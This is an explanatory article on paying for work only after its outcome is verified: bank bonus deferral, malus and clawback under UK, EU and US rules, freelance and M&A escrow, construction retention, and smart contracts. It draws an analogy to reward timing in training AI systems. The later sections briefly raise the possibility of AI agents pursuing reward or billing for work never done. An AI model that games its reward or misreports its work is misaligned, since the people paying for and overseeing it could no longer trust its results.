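# Deferred reward, escrow and clawbacks: paying only when the outcome has been verified

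## Why the time of payment matters

Deferred reward, escrow and clawback tie payment to a result that nobody can check at the time of the work. Under deferral, the payer awards the money now and hands it over later. Under escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it once an agreed condition is met. Under a clawback, the worker gets the money at the start and must return it if the result turns out badly. Banks use deferral and clawback for bonuses, and escrow is common in commerce. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related choice when they train a system by reward. They can score an action as soon as it looks good, or wait for its consequences.

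Suppose a bank pays its loan officers $600 for every loan they sign, and the borrowers repay or default over the following five years. Two officers each receive 100 applications, 80 from people who would repay and 20 from people who would default, but telling them apart takes hours of checking. The careless officer signs all 100. The careful officer does the checking and rejects 18 of the 20 who would default, along with 4 who would repay, by mistake. The bank makes $3,000 on each repaid loan and loses $20,000 on each default.

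| | Careless officer | Careful officer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans signed | 100 | 78 |
| Repayments / defaults | 80 / 20 | 76 / 2 |
| Pay at $600 per signing | $60,000 | $46,800 |
| Pay at $600 per repayment | $48,000 | $45,600 |
| Pay at $600 per repayment, less $1,200 per default | $24,000 | $43,200 |
| Bank's result before officers' pay | −$160,000 | +$188,000 |

When the fee is paid at signing, the careless officer earns $13,200 more than the careful one. Paying the same fee at repayment narrows the gap to $2,400, because the careful officer still forgoes four $600 fees on good borrowers and gains nothing for catching 18 bad ones. If the bank also deducts an amount D from the officer's pay for each default, the careful officer earns 18D − $2,400 more than the careless one, which is positive for any D above about $133. If the careful officer would want $10,000 for the extra hours of checking,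 D has to exceed about $689. A bank that pays in full at signing cannot make this deduction, because it does not yet know which loans will fail.

These figures are invented, but both kinds of pay exist. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, lets mortgage lenders pay originators a sum fixed in advance for every loan (its example is $600) or base their pay on "the long-term performance of the originator's loans".

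### Hidden effort and limited liability

Economists call the party that pays for work the principal and the party that does it the agent. Here, the bank is the principal and the loan officer is the agent. The outcome is the final result the principal cares about, in this case whether the borrower repays. The number of signed loans is a proxy, an earlier measurement that the bank uses in place of the outcome. The verification lag is the time between when a loan is signed and when the bank can tell whether it is good.

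The lag between making a loan and learning that it is bad can be shorter than the loan's term. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, reports an experiment with Indian loan officers that used real small-business loans. The median loan ran for 36 months, but more than 90% of defaults came in the first five. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2018), which coordinates national financial authorities, noted in its guidance on pay that misconduct can stay hidden for longer, often for years.

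The careless officer's shortcut is an example of moral hazard, a hidden action whose cost falls on the party that pays. The bank sees a signed file from either officer but cannot see how much checking went into it. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied this problem at one of the largest US commercial banks. In 2005 the bank moved about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. The bonus formula gave half its weight to the dollar amount lent, a quarter to the number of loans and a quarter to the speed of the decision. New loans rose by 31%, loan size by 15% and the default rate by 24%.

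The number of applications had not risen, and the approved loans looked no worse on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers were overlooking unfavourable information about borrowers that the measurable data did not capture. Defaults rose even though officers lost the bonus if a review after approval found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. Two features of the pilot make it harder to attribute the results to pay alone. The bank assigned officers to groups by their personnel computer system, not at random, although the two groups' loans had not differed significantly in the year before. It also gave the bonus group the new duty of finding customers at the same time as the new pay.

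A bank cannot simply charge the officer for every bad loan, because limited liability means an agent cannot be made to pay back more than it has. The careless officer's 20 defaults cost the bank $400,000, against $60,000 in fees. Cole and colleagues point out that officers decide on sums far larger than any penalty a bank could enforce. Under the deduction in the table, an officer with 100 signed loans earns $60,000 minus $1,800 for each default, so the 34th default wipes out the pay and later ones cost the officer nothing. An officer near that point has little to lose from a risky loan.

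*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) restates the classical model of such contracts. The agent chooses an action μ at some cost to itself, and the action determines the probability q(o | μ) of each outcome o. The principal commits in advance to a payment c(o) for each outcome, knowing that the agent will respond with whatever action suits it best. Each payment must be at least zero, a condition called limited liability, and at most a budget B.

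The contracts in the Indian experiment are a small example. In the baseline version, an officer received 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted and 10 rupees for declining an application. An officer who puts the chance of repayment at p therefore expects 20p rupees from approving, which is more than the 10 for declining only when p is above one half.

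The classical model leaves out time, but a human agent may value later pay less. Suppose the careful officer values a dollar a year from now at 90 cents. A dollar in year five is then worth 59 cents today, while the hours of checking still cost $10,000 now. The deduction needed to make care worthwhile rises from $689 to about $1,074. Impatience is one possible reason for such discounting, but Cole and colleagues observe that officers who cannot borrow, or who fear leaving the employer before the pay date, would discount later pay just as heavily.

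### Who holds the money during the wait

In the example of the careless officer's $60,000, the timeline runs from signing in year 0 to the last repayment in year 5. The FSB's *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024) defines malus and clawback by reference to vesting, the moment when deferred pay becomes the agent's own. Malus cuts deferred pay before it vests, while clawback recovers pay that has already vested or that the agent has already received.

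Under deferral with malus, the bank announces the award in year 0 but keeps the cash. It reduces the award as defaults occur, and in year 5 it pays the officer what is left. The bank both holds the money and decides how much to pay, so the officer has only a promise and bears the risk that the bank fails or cuts the award without good cause.

Under escrow, the bank gives the $60,000 to a third party in year 0 with a written condition, for example that no more than five of the loans default by the end of year 5. The third party later pays the officer if the condition is met and returns the money to the bank if it isn't. The bank and the officer rely on the third party's solvency and goodwill instead of each other's, and on the condition being clear enough for an outsider to apply.

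With a clawback, the officer receives the cash in year 0 and can spend it. If the loans fail, the bank demands the money back, and if the officer refuses, a court decides. The bank now bears the risk of not recovering the money, because the officer may have spent it or left the firm, and in some countries labour law bars recovery. National authorities told the FSB that clawback was the hardest of these tools to apply.

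| | Who holds the money, years 0–5 | Who decides | Who is exposed if the other side defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral with malus | The bank | The bank, usually through its board | The officer |
| Escrow | A third party | The third party, under the agreed condition | Neither, so long as the third party is sound |
| Clawback | The officer | The bank, then a court | The bank |

In return for that risk, a clawback can recover money already paid, which malus cannot, and so loosens limited liability. Cole and colleagues imitated a clawback by giving some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose by approving bad loans. They chose that amount so that an officer could cover the full penalty for the worst possible decisions in a session, which was 200 rupees. A bank can also combine arrangements, as bonus rules often require, by deferring part of a bonus and keeping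 a right to recover it after vesting.

### Reward in the training of AI systems

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by giving numerical rewards and making rewarded behaviour more likely. The system picks its actions by a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. What counts for learning is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on:

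G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives priority to near-term rewards. An update then changes the policy. In REINFORCE, a basic method that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the update after taking action a in situation s is, in simplified form:

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

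Here θ is the system's adjustable parameters, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and η is the size of the step. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that the parameters must move to make the action more likely, and a positive return moves them that way. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) works through an example with a return of −1, which moves the parameters the opposite way and makes the system less likely to choose that action again.

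Suppose such a system does the loan officer's job. If the trainer gives +1 for every approval on the day it is made, each update makes approval more likely whoever the applicant is, and the system ends up approving everyone. If the trainer waits and gives +1 for a repayment, −2 for a default and 0 for declining, approval has a positive expected reward only when the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. These rewards are in the same ratio as the officer's $600 and $1,200, so the same loans are worth approving.

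The analogy with pay holds for the design problem because in both cases a principal has a proxy that can be measured quickly and an outcome that is known only later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) formalises the reward function as an incomplete contract between a principal and a language model. It adds that the model implicitly accepts or rejects the contract, which strains the comparison, because an officer can turn down a job but a training update changes the model regardless.

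The larger difference is that a trained model does not save or spend its reward, which is used only to compute the training update. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the principal, the overseer of training, as caring about the behaviour that rewards induce and not directly about the rewards. Several features of pay therefore have no equivalent in training. Reward costs the trainer nothing to issue, so there is no budget B. Rewards can be negative, so there is no limited liability. The model is owed nothing that a bankrupt trainer could fail to pay, so there is no one for escrow to protect.

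A trainer who rewards a loan approval in year 0 and learns in year 3 that the borrower defaulted can try to claw back the reward by issuing a negative one, but the first update will have influenced the model's decisions in the meantime. To undo that update properly, the trainer would have to retrain from an earlier copy of the model.

When reward is delayed, the policy cannot learn from an outcome until the evidence arrives, and the trainer must then work out which of many earlier actions caused that outcome, a problem known as credit assignment. The delay makes the reward count for less only through the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9 per year, a reward in year 5 counts for 59% of its face value, as it did for the officer. The trainer can remove this discount by setting γ to 1, but whoever pays the officer cannot choose the officer's discount rate.

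Some researchers disagree about how indifferent a trained model is to reward. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that RL agents will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake. A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that this claim can fail even for the simple update shown above, because of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that can itself learn. If such a system did pursue reward, its preferences about when reward arrives would matter, much as the officer's do. The account of delay here assumes the more ordinary case, in which the system does not pursue reward.

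AI agents that perform paid services need separate treatment because real money changes hands. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that pay-for-performance cannot readily apply to them because they lack the self-interest it relies on, and that giving them self-interest would create the conflict that such pay is meant to resolve. It also notes that these agents often fail through lack of competence, which a bonus cannot fix. (Training reward can help here, because the update can build skill.) *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models AI agents as maximising money, but concedes that this partly conflates them with the companies that provide them. For most deferred fees, it makes more sense to treat the company as the agent, because it has a bank account, costs and a reason to want the final payment. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether the software itself responds to the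 terms, arguing that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it.

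## Holding back part of a bonus until its results are known

The economic case for withholding pay started with officials who take bribes. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government should pay the people who enforce its laws. An online summary of their model, *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), sets it out over two periods, with the government choosing the wage in each. Suppose an inspector takes a bribe b in the first period and the government finds out with probability p. The inspector then loses the second-period wage w₂ and falls back on outside work that pays v. Refusing the bribe is the better choice when

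p(w₂ − v) > b

To deter an inspector from taking a £1,000 bribe when the chance of detection is 10%, the later wage has to exceed outside pay by more than £10,000. The harder the offence is to detect, the larger this premium has to be. The government can recover the cost by charging inspectors an entrance fee. The fee works as a bond that honest inspectors earn back through the high later wage and that those who take bribes risk losing.

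Few people could pay a £10,000 bond on their first day at work. In *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (1982), Lazear restates his 1979 argument, in which the employer collects the bond gradually by paying junior workers less than they produce, and later pays senior workers more than they produce. The economist Lang describes the low early wages as a bond that workers get back later, or forfeit if the firm catches them shirking.

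Suppose a worker produces £50,000 a year for four years and is paid £35,000, £45,000, £55,000 and £65,000. Total pay equals total output, ignoring interest, but after two years the firm is holding £20,000 of the worker's money. If shirking at that point carries a 20% risk of dismissal, a worker who shirks loses £4,000 on average. By the end of the fourth year the firm has paid everything back and the worker has no deferred pay left to lose, so Lazear suggests a pension large enough to deter shirking in the last period.

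Lazear collected data on 244 of the largest US pension plans, covering about 8 million workers. Many of the plans were worth more to workers who retired early. He concludes that firms were buying out older staff whose pay had risen above their output, as the bonding argument predicts. The data provide less evidence on whether the prospect of that pay had made anyone work harder.

An employer that holds a bond can also abuse it. Lazear points out that a firm and a worker may disagree over whether a dismissal was for shirking, and that a firm that wants someone to quit may make the job miserable. He traces the US pension law of 1974 to many such disputes. But he notes that a law requiring pensions to vest takes away the firm's means of rewarding good service, because the worker keeps the money whether or not the service was good.

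### The diagnosis after 2008

In these models workers lose the bond only when the employer catches and dismisses them. That is little help with a banker whose risky loans look like good business for years. Many banks already held back shares before the 2008 crisis, but employees forfeited them only if they left. *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), published by the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, proposed making forfeiture depend on how the employee's decisions turned out.

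The Forum complained that banks had paid generous bonuses out of high short-term profits without enough regard for the risks behind them. The bonuses left the banks with less money to absorb losses when they came. The Forum compared two employees who earn the bank the same profit this year. One is a trader who closes every position by the evening. The other originates long-term assets that bring in large fees at once but may lose money at any time over their life. Many pay systems would have rewarded the two similarly.

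Some of the profits existed only on paper. Exotic products often had no market price, so banks valued them with models, which the staff who ran the business could influence. Banks sometimes counted expected future revenue as profit for the current year, though it might never arrive. Bonuses also didn't fall much in bad years. When a bank as a whole lost money, most employees still received a significant portion of what they had earned in the boom.

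The Financial Stability Forum cited several surveys in which more than 80% of market participants thought pay had contributed to the build-up of risk. The surveys are evidence of industry opinion, and the Forum did not regard pay as the sole cause of the crisis.

The Forum recommended that banks estimate the risk when they award a bonus and reduce the bonus accordingly, but also make pay depend on later results, with room for the board's own judgement. It expected employees to find risks that the bank had measured badly, and exploiting these is less attractive if pay also depends on results. The reduction at the time of the award is still needed because some risks cause huge losses only once in many years, and an employee who plans to leave soon could otherwise ignore them.

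For the second method, the Forum proposed putting part of the bonus, in some cases all of it, into "the equivalent of an escrow account". The bank would reverse the award if the firm did badly or if the employee's positions lost money. (The Forum called this a clawback, but the current term is malus.) Employees who left the bank would not get the money early.

Even if deferring bonuses is in a bank's own interest, regulators had to insist on it because banks compete for staff, according to the Forum. A bank that is alone in deferring bonuses will lose people to banks that pay at once, and market participants doubted that change would last unless it was industry-wide and global. The FSB (2009) followed in September with figures for the G20 countries. Banks should defer 40% to 60% of variable pay for senior executives and other major risk takers, and more than 60% for the most senior, for at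 least three years. More than half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments, and banks should cut unvested amounts after losses.

### A £1 million bonus under the British rules

The UK used to require banks to hold back bonuses for well over three years, but it recently shortened the period. In *PS21/25* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the country's banks, and the UK's conduct regulator set a single minimum of four years from October 2025. The rule covers "material risk takers", employees whose work can significantly affect the bank's risks. It exempts small banks and anyone who earns no more than £660,000 in total and receives no more than 33% of it as bonus.

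Suppose a senior manager receives a bonus of £1 million. The bank will have started from a risk-adjusted measure of performance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025), which explains how banks should apply the rules, also tells them that where profits are based on model valuations, they should adjust those profits for changes in a more prudent valuation. This adjustment deals with some of the paper profits that worried the Forum.

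The bank must pay at least half of the bonus, £500,000, in shares or other non-cash instruments. It must also defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest:

0.40 × £660,000 + 0.60 × £340,000 = £264,000 + £204,000 = £468,000

The manager receives the other £532,000 straight away, although the PRA expects the bank to make the manager keep any shares that form part of it for at least a year. The £468,000 may vest no faster than in four equal steps of £117,000, one on each anniversary of the award.

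Suppose that after 20 months the bank starts investigating loans that the manager approved. One instalment has already vested, so £351,000 remains. The PRA expects the bank to freeze all of it, including the instalment due at 24 months, until the bank has reached a decision and told the manager. The manager can give their side. If the bank clears the manager, the frozen instalment vests. Otherwise, the bank can cancel some or all of the £351,000.

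The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2025) lists three events after which a bank should reduce unvested pay, as a minimum:

- reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error by the employee;
- a material downturn in the financial performance of the bank or the business unit;
- a material failure of risk management in the bank or the business unit.

A downturn can therefore cost employees money even if nobody did anything wrong. But it isn't one of the events that require a bank to try to recover bonuses after vesting, so pay that the bank still holds is exposed to more kinds of bad result.

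When deciding how much to cut, the bank should consider its losses, any fines, the cost of compensating customers and the damage to its reputation. The PRA expects it to look beyond the person directly at fault to colleagues who should have noticed the problem and senior staff responsible for the area. If the bank acts before it knows the full cost, it should review the amount later.

The bank can cancel only what it still holds, but that includes awards from other years. A manager who receives £1 million every year has four awards outstanding just after each new one, worth £468,000, £351,000, £234,000 and £117,000. Together they form a bond of £1.17 million. This partly loosens the limited liability described earlier, although the bond shrinks as soon as the bonuses stop.

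Two other rules stop employees from escaping the risk. Employees must promise not to hedge, for example by paying a third party to compensate them for any reduction. When a new employer replaces deferred pay that someone loses by changing jobs, the replacement should vest no faster than the original. If the old bank decides that it would have cut the award, the new bank has to apply that decision to the replacement. The Forum had called replacement awards "a difficult problem", because a banker who could count on one had little reason to care what happened at the old bank.

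### What changed in October 2025

Before the reform, higher-paid senior managers waited up to seven years for their deferred bonuses to vest in full. For a bonus of £1 million, the bank had to defer 60% of the whole amount, and the first instalment could not vest until year three.

| £1 million bonus for a higher-paid senior manager | Former rule | Rule since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
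| Fastest vesting | £120,000 a year, years 3–7 | £117,000 a year, years 1–4 |
| Unvested after the second anniversary | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| Unvested after the fourth anniversary | £360,000 | £0 |
| Average wait for the deferred part | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Bond if the bonus recurs every year | £3 million | £1.17 million |
| Most the bank can pay in cash at once | £200,000 | £500,000 |

The deferred amount falls by 22%, but the bond held against a manager with steady bonuses falls by 61%, because each award also vests much sooner. The last row reflects a separate change to the rules on paying in shares. Banks previously had to pay half of each part, immediate and deferred, in cash and half in shares. They can now put all of the deferred £468,000 into shares, add £32,000 of shares to the immediate part and pay the remaining £500,000 in cash.

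The new rates also remove a sudden jump in the amount deferred. The 60% rate used to apply to the whole bonus once it reached £500,000, so for most employees one extra pound at that threshold meant deferring another £100,000. The higher rate now applies only to the part of a bonus above £660,000.

The regulators first proposed five years for senior managers but reduced this to four after consulting the industry. Their reasons in *PS21/25* included competitiveness, simplicity and internal data showing that 70% of bad outcomes had come to light within four years. For problems that surface later, they rely on the freeze during investigations, cuts to other years' awards and a right to recover bonuses that lasts at least seven years.

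Banks may also apply the shorter schedule to earlier awards that have not yet vested. This is harder to defend if deferred pay is meant to serve as a bond. Managers made the decisions behind those awards expecting to wait up to seven years, and the bank can now release the awards before the results are known.

### Deferred shares and deferred cash

Deferred cash keeps its face value unless the bank fails or decides to cut it, while deferred shares lose value as soon as the share price falls. If the whole £468,000 is in shares and the price drops by 30%, the manager loses about £140,000 without any investigation. The PRA says it wants more of the deferred part to be in shares because their value is sensitive to the firm's performance.

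For most employees, though, the share price depends little on their own work. A trader who loses £10 million at a bank worth £20 billion reduces its value by 0.05%, which takes £234 off a holding of £468,000. The Financial Stability Forum reported that most staff below executive level saw the firm's results as almost independent of what they did, so they discounted the shares heavily and tried to increase their cash bonus. Malus can penalise such a trader much more than a fall in the share price, because it lets the bank cancel the trader's own award. The PRA therefore wants the terms of share awards to let the bank reduce the number of shares.

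Deferred shares may also encourage the risk-taking that deferral is meant to discourage, because a banker who holds them gains if a gamble succeeds. Deferred cash offers no such gain, and its holder mainly needs the bank to survive and malus not to be applied. The Forum did not think that replacing cash with equity was always safer. It was warier still of ordinary share options, which gain value when the share price rises but cannot fall below zero. Under the British rules, the non-cash half of a bonus should, where possible, include both shares and debt-like instruments that the bank can write down or convert into equity.

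### Deferral in the EU and the United States

The EU's minimum is also four years for most material risk takers, but five for directors and senior management at significant banks. Until 2025, the British rulebook set the same two periods, plus seven years for higher-paid senior managers. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *UK bankers' remuneration reform*, calls the seven-year period "gold-plating" of rules derived from EU law. UK rules are now slightly more lenient than the EU's for top management. The UK has also dropped EU-derived guidelines that barred dividends on deferred shares and made senior bankers hold those shares for up to a year after vesting.

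The United States has no equivalent minimum. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six federal agencies to write joint rules against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies missed their nine-month deadline (bankregblog, *The Third Attempt at Section 956*). They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but finalized neither (Davis Polk, 2024).

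In May 2024 some of the agencies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), proposed the 2016 text again, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join them. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the FDIC's chairman said the proposal would not advance unless all the agencies joined. The FDIC withdrew from the proposal in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). By September the rule had moved to the long-term part of the federal regulatory agenda (*Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025). US supervisors have meanwhile used general guidance from 2010, which sets no minimum percentage or period for deferral.

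### When banks raise salaries instead

Deferral applies only to bonuses, so a bank can avoid much of it by paying higher salaries. Suppose that under the former British rule a bank moved £400,000 of the £1 million bonus into salary. It would have had to defer £360,000 of the remaining £600,000. Under the new, milder rule, a bank that keeps the full £1 million as bonus defers £468,000. In this example the new rule puts more money at risk, though for half as long on average.

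The British regulators make a version of this argument in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). They acknowledge a trend towards fixed pay and hope that shorter deferral will help to reverse it. A bank can cut bonuses quickly after a bad year or a bad decision, but it can't easily cut salaries. Allowing interest and dividends on deferred pay serves the same end by making a bonus worth more to someone who has to wait for it.

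The UK's cap on bonuses relative to fixed pay had also pushed banks towards salaries, because a bank at the cap could raise someone's total pay only by raising the salary as well. The UK removed the cap in 2023, though the EU still has one, and the regulators report that several firms have since announced plans for higher ratios of bonus to fixed pay. Each UK bank now sets its own maximum ratio and must be able to explain it to the supervisor.

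The FSB standards call for a "substantial proportion" of risk takers' pay to be variable but give no figure. The PRA focuses mainly on how banks structure pay and generally leaves the amount to their remuneration committees, so a bank can still choose high salaries and small bonuses.

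## Placing the money with a third party

A bank that defers a bonus keeps the money and decides whether the employee will get it. Regulators limit how banks use that power, but most people who buy and sell work have no such oversight. In escrow, a third party holds the money and gains nothing by keeping it or by paying the wrong side.

Suppose a client offers a programmer $1,000 to build a website. The site is worth $1,500 to the client, and building it takes $600 worth of the programmer's time. Suppose also that a client who rejects the finished site can use it anyway. The table lists the client's gain first and the programmer's second.

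| Who holds the $1,000 | Both keep the bargain | Programmer delivers nothing | Client falsely rejects good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | $500 / $400 | $0 / $0 | $1,500 / −$600 |
| The programmer | $500 / $400 | −$1,000 / $1,000 | $500 / $400 |
| A third party that judges correctly | $500 / $400 | $0 / $0 | $500 / $400 |

If the client holds the money, they can gain $1,500 instead of $500 by rejecting good work, and a programmer who expects this will not start. If the programmer is paid in advance, they can gain $1,000 instead of $400 by disappearing, and a client who expects this will not pay. Either way, they lose a deal worth a combined $900 to them. With escrow, neither can gain by cheating, because a programmer who delivers nothing earns nothing and a client who complains falsely still pays.

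Courts and reputation also discourage cheating, and people are less tempted to cheat someone they expect to deal with again. Escrow is therefore more useful between strangers, especially when the sum is too small to sue over.

### From deposit to release on a freelance marketplace

On the freelance marketplace Upwork, the client deposits the price of a piece of work in advance, and Upwork releases the money when the client approves the work. Upwork used to call this money escrow and now calls it "project funds". According to Upwork, the client has 14 days after the freelancer submits the work to approve it, ask for changes or request a refund. If the client asks for changes, the 14 days restart when the freelancer resubmits. The freelancer has seven days to respond to a refund request. If the client does nothing, Upwork releases the money. It then holds the funds for five more days as a precaution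 against fraud and reversed card payments.

Upwork's *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute* describes disputes as rare. A dispute begins with a non-binding stage. If that fails, the client and freelancer can go to binding arbitration, which Upwork says usually takes about 30 days. They normally split the arbitration fee. If only one side pays its share, that side gets the money in escrow without a hearing, and if neither pays, the money goes back to the client.

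These default rules matter most for small jobs. A client who forgets to look at the work pays for it, however bad it is. A freelancer who decides the sum isn't worth an arbitration fee loses the money, even if the client doesn't pay the fee either.

### False statements in the sale of a company

The seller of a company tells the buyer many things about it, such as that it has paid its taxes and has no hidden debts. The buyer may discover that one of these statements is false only after running the company for some months, by which time the seller may have spent the money. An escrow keeps part of the price available to compensate the buyer.

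Suppose a company sells for $50 million and the buyer puts 10% of that, $5 million, in escrow for 12 months. In month eight the buyer finds an unpaid tax bill of $250,000 and makes a claim for it. At the end of the year the sellers receive $4.75 million, and the other $250,000 stays in escrow until the two sides settle the claim.

These terms are typical of deals without insurance. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), a law firm's summary of a study of more than 2,300 deals, puts the median escrow for such claims in 2025 at 10% of the price. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026), which covers more than 160 recent agreements, found the same median percentage and a median escrow period of 12 months.

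Buyers make claims fairly often, but usually for a small part of the escrow. The *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report* from SRS Acquiom, which represents selling shareholders after a sale, examined more than 850 acquisitions whose escrows had fully paid out between mid-2022 and mid-2024. Buyers made at least one claim in 28% of the deals, and the median claim over a false statement was for 5% of the escrow. Disputed claims took a median of 5.6 months to resolve. Among deals with claims, 3.7% had one that went to a judgment in court or arbitration.

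J.P. Morgan's *2025 M&A Holdback Escrow Study* (2025) reports a higher rate, with claims in 39% of more than 2,400 deals, but it also counts price adjustments and expenses. The two sides resolved 81% of claims within a year. Neither study shows whether a neutral holder makes disputes less common. SRS Acquiom's figures mix true escrows with money that the buyer kept back for the same purpose.

Many sellers also agree to an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the company does under the buyer. The buyer then both runs the business and holds the money. SRS Acquiom looked at 100 deals whose earnouts had fallen due. Sellers contested the result in 28 and obtained a larger payment in only 17% of the contested cases. Some of those complaints may have had little merit, so the low success rate doesn't prove that buyers cheated.

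Insurance has replaced much of this escrow. When an insurer covers false statements by the seller, the median escrow falls to 0.5% of the price, according to Fasken. Seyfarth found such insurance in about 62% of its deals. The sellers get nearly all their money at once, but they have less to lose from a careless statement. They still risk losing money if they deceive the buyer deliberately, because 95% of the insured deals made an exception for fraud.

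### Retention money in construction

Construction clients also hold back part of the price, but they normally keep it themselves. They usually withhold 3% to 5% of each payment as security against defects, according to Gowling WLG's *The Commercial Payments Bill* (2026). Main contractors do the same to their subcontractors. On a £1 million job at 5%, the builder waits for £50,000. Under JCT's widely used standard contract, the client can keep half of the retained money until the building is practically complete and the rest until the end of the period for repairing defects, according to the law firm Trowers.

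Retention is therefore closer to deferral than to escrow, and the builder is like the programmer whose client holds the money. The Department for Business and Trade's *Late Payments* (2025) cites a British government review, completed in 2018, which estimated that clients in England held about £4.5 billion in retentions each year. Of the surveyed contractors with experience of retention, 71% had received the money late. More than half of the survey's participants had at some point failed to receive some or all of it.

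Most clients keep retention money in their main bank account. If the client goes bankrupt, the builder becomes an unsecured creditor. Of the contractors surveyed, 44% had lost retention money through a bankruptcy further up the chain, although this happened on only about 1% of their contracts. Gowling WLG reports that members of the House of Lords have recently cited figures that count payments instead of contractors, with around 65% of retentions paid late and almost 25% never paid.

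In 2025 the UK government consulted on whether to ban retention or to let clients continue withholding money but make them protect it with a separate bank account, insurance or a surety bond. A separate account would have moved retention closer to escrow. The government's *Late payment consultation* (2026) reports that 87% of responses favoured reform, with 62% of respondents expecting a ban to work and 65% expecting protection to work.

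The government chose the ban, mainly because it would be simpler to legislate, easier to enforce and cheaper for the industry. Many respondents also said that the sums withheld rarely covered the cost of defects or a bankruptcy. This weakens the case for retention as insurance, but a builder may still come back to fix a leaking roof to collect the last £25,000. Mondaq's *Report Stage Completed, Third Reading Next* (2026) notes that property owners make this argument against the ban. Protected accounts would have kept that incentive and removed most of the risk from bankruptcy.

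The Commercial Payments Bill, which contains the ban, had reached its second reading in the House of Commons by 10 November 2026, according to Clarke Willmott's *The Retention Ban* (2026). Many expect it to become law in 2027, with a two-year transition. After that, a client who withheld retention money would owe a penalty of £40 or half the amount withheld, whichever is greater, as Mondaq's *The Commercial Payments Bill* explains.

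Clarke Willmott expects clients to turn to bonds, parent company guarantees, and escrow or project bank accounts. Unlike withholding cash, these cost the client money, so some clients will try to pass the expense on to subcontractors. Escrow may also fall under the bill's broad definition of retention if the client funds it by deducting money from the builder's pay.

### Software that pays unless someone objects

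A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. It can check whether a deadline has passed, but not whether a website is well made. A common solution is to accept the worker's word unless someone objects. The worker reports that the job is done and posts a bond. Anyone can then dispute the report by posting a matching bond within a set period, called the challenge window. If nobody does, the program pays the worker. Otherwise, a panel or a vote settles the dispute, and the loser forfeits some or all of their bond.

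The bond discourages baseless disputes. Suppose the client and the programmer each post a bond B on top of the price P, and the winner of a dispute takes the loser's whole bond. A client who wins recovers P and gains B, while a client who loses is out by B. If the client's chance of winning is p, disputing pays when

p(P + B) > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (P + 2B)

With a price of $1,000 and bonds of $200, the client gains on average by disputing whenever the chance of winning is above 14%. Bonds of $1,000 raise that threshold to 33%. Larger bonds therefore prevent more false complaints, but they also shut out clients with a good case and little cash.

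Someone still has to check the work during the window. If a check costs the client $60 and exposing a failure brings in $1,200, checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of jobs fail. A programmer who fails less often than that can expect the client not to check, and can then get away with an occasional failure. Cheaper checks reduce this problem, as do random checks made regardless of the programmer's record.

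### Payments to AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents that hire one another. A smart contract holds the payment, and the agent doing the work puts up a stake. The party that ordered the work can dispute the result within a set window by posting a matching bond, and a panel decides. Errors found later damage the agent's reputation. If agent A hires B and B hires C, B has to verify C's work and remains answerable to A for all of it. The paper acknowledges that verification can fail.

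Much of the other work concerns what the verifier should check. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that an AI judge compare the output with the terms of the contract and return a pass or a fail, because a smart contract cannot assess quality. In *TessPay* (2026), the escrow pays only after checking a cryptographic record of the instructions the agent received, the model's responses and the external tools it used. This makes it hard to charge for work that was never done, but an agent can carry out every recorded step and still produce a poor result.

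*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) replaces the judge with a mathematical proof. In its example, an agent must book a hotel with a rating of at least 7 for each of three nights, obtain a visa, spend no more than 2,000 and disclose personal data only to the consulate. A small program checks a proof before each action and blocks any action that would break the terms. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the escrow pays without anyone's approval. If the deadline comes first, the escrow returns the money. The method suits goals that the parties can write as exact conditions on recorded facts, such as the hotel's listed rating, but it cannot establish that the room is quiet.

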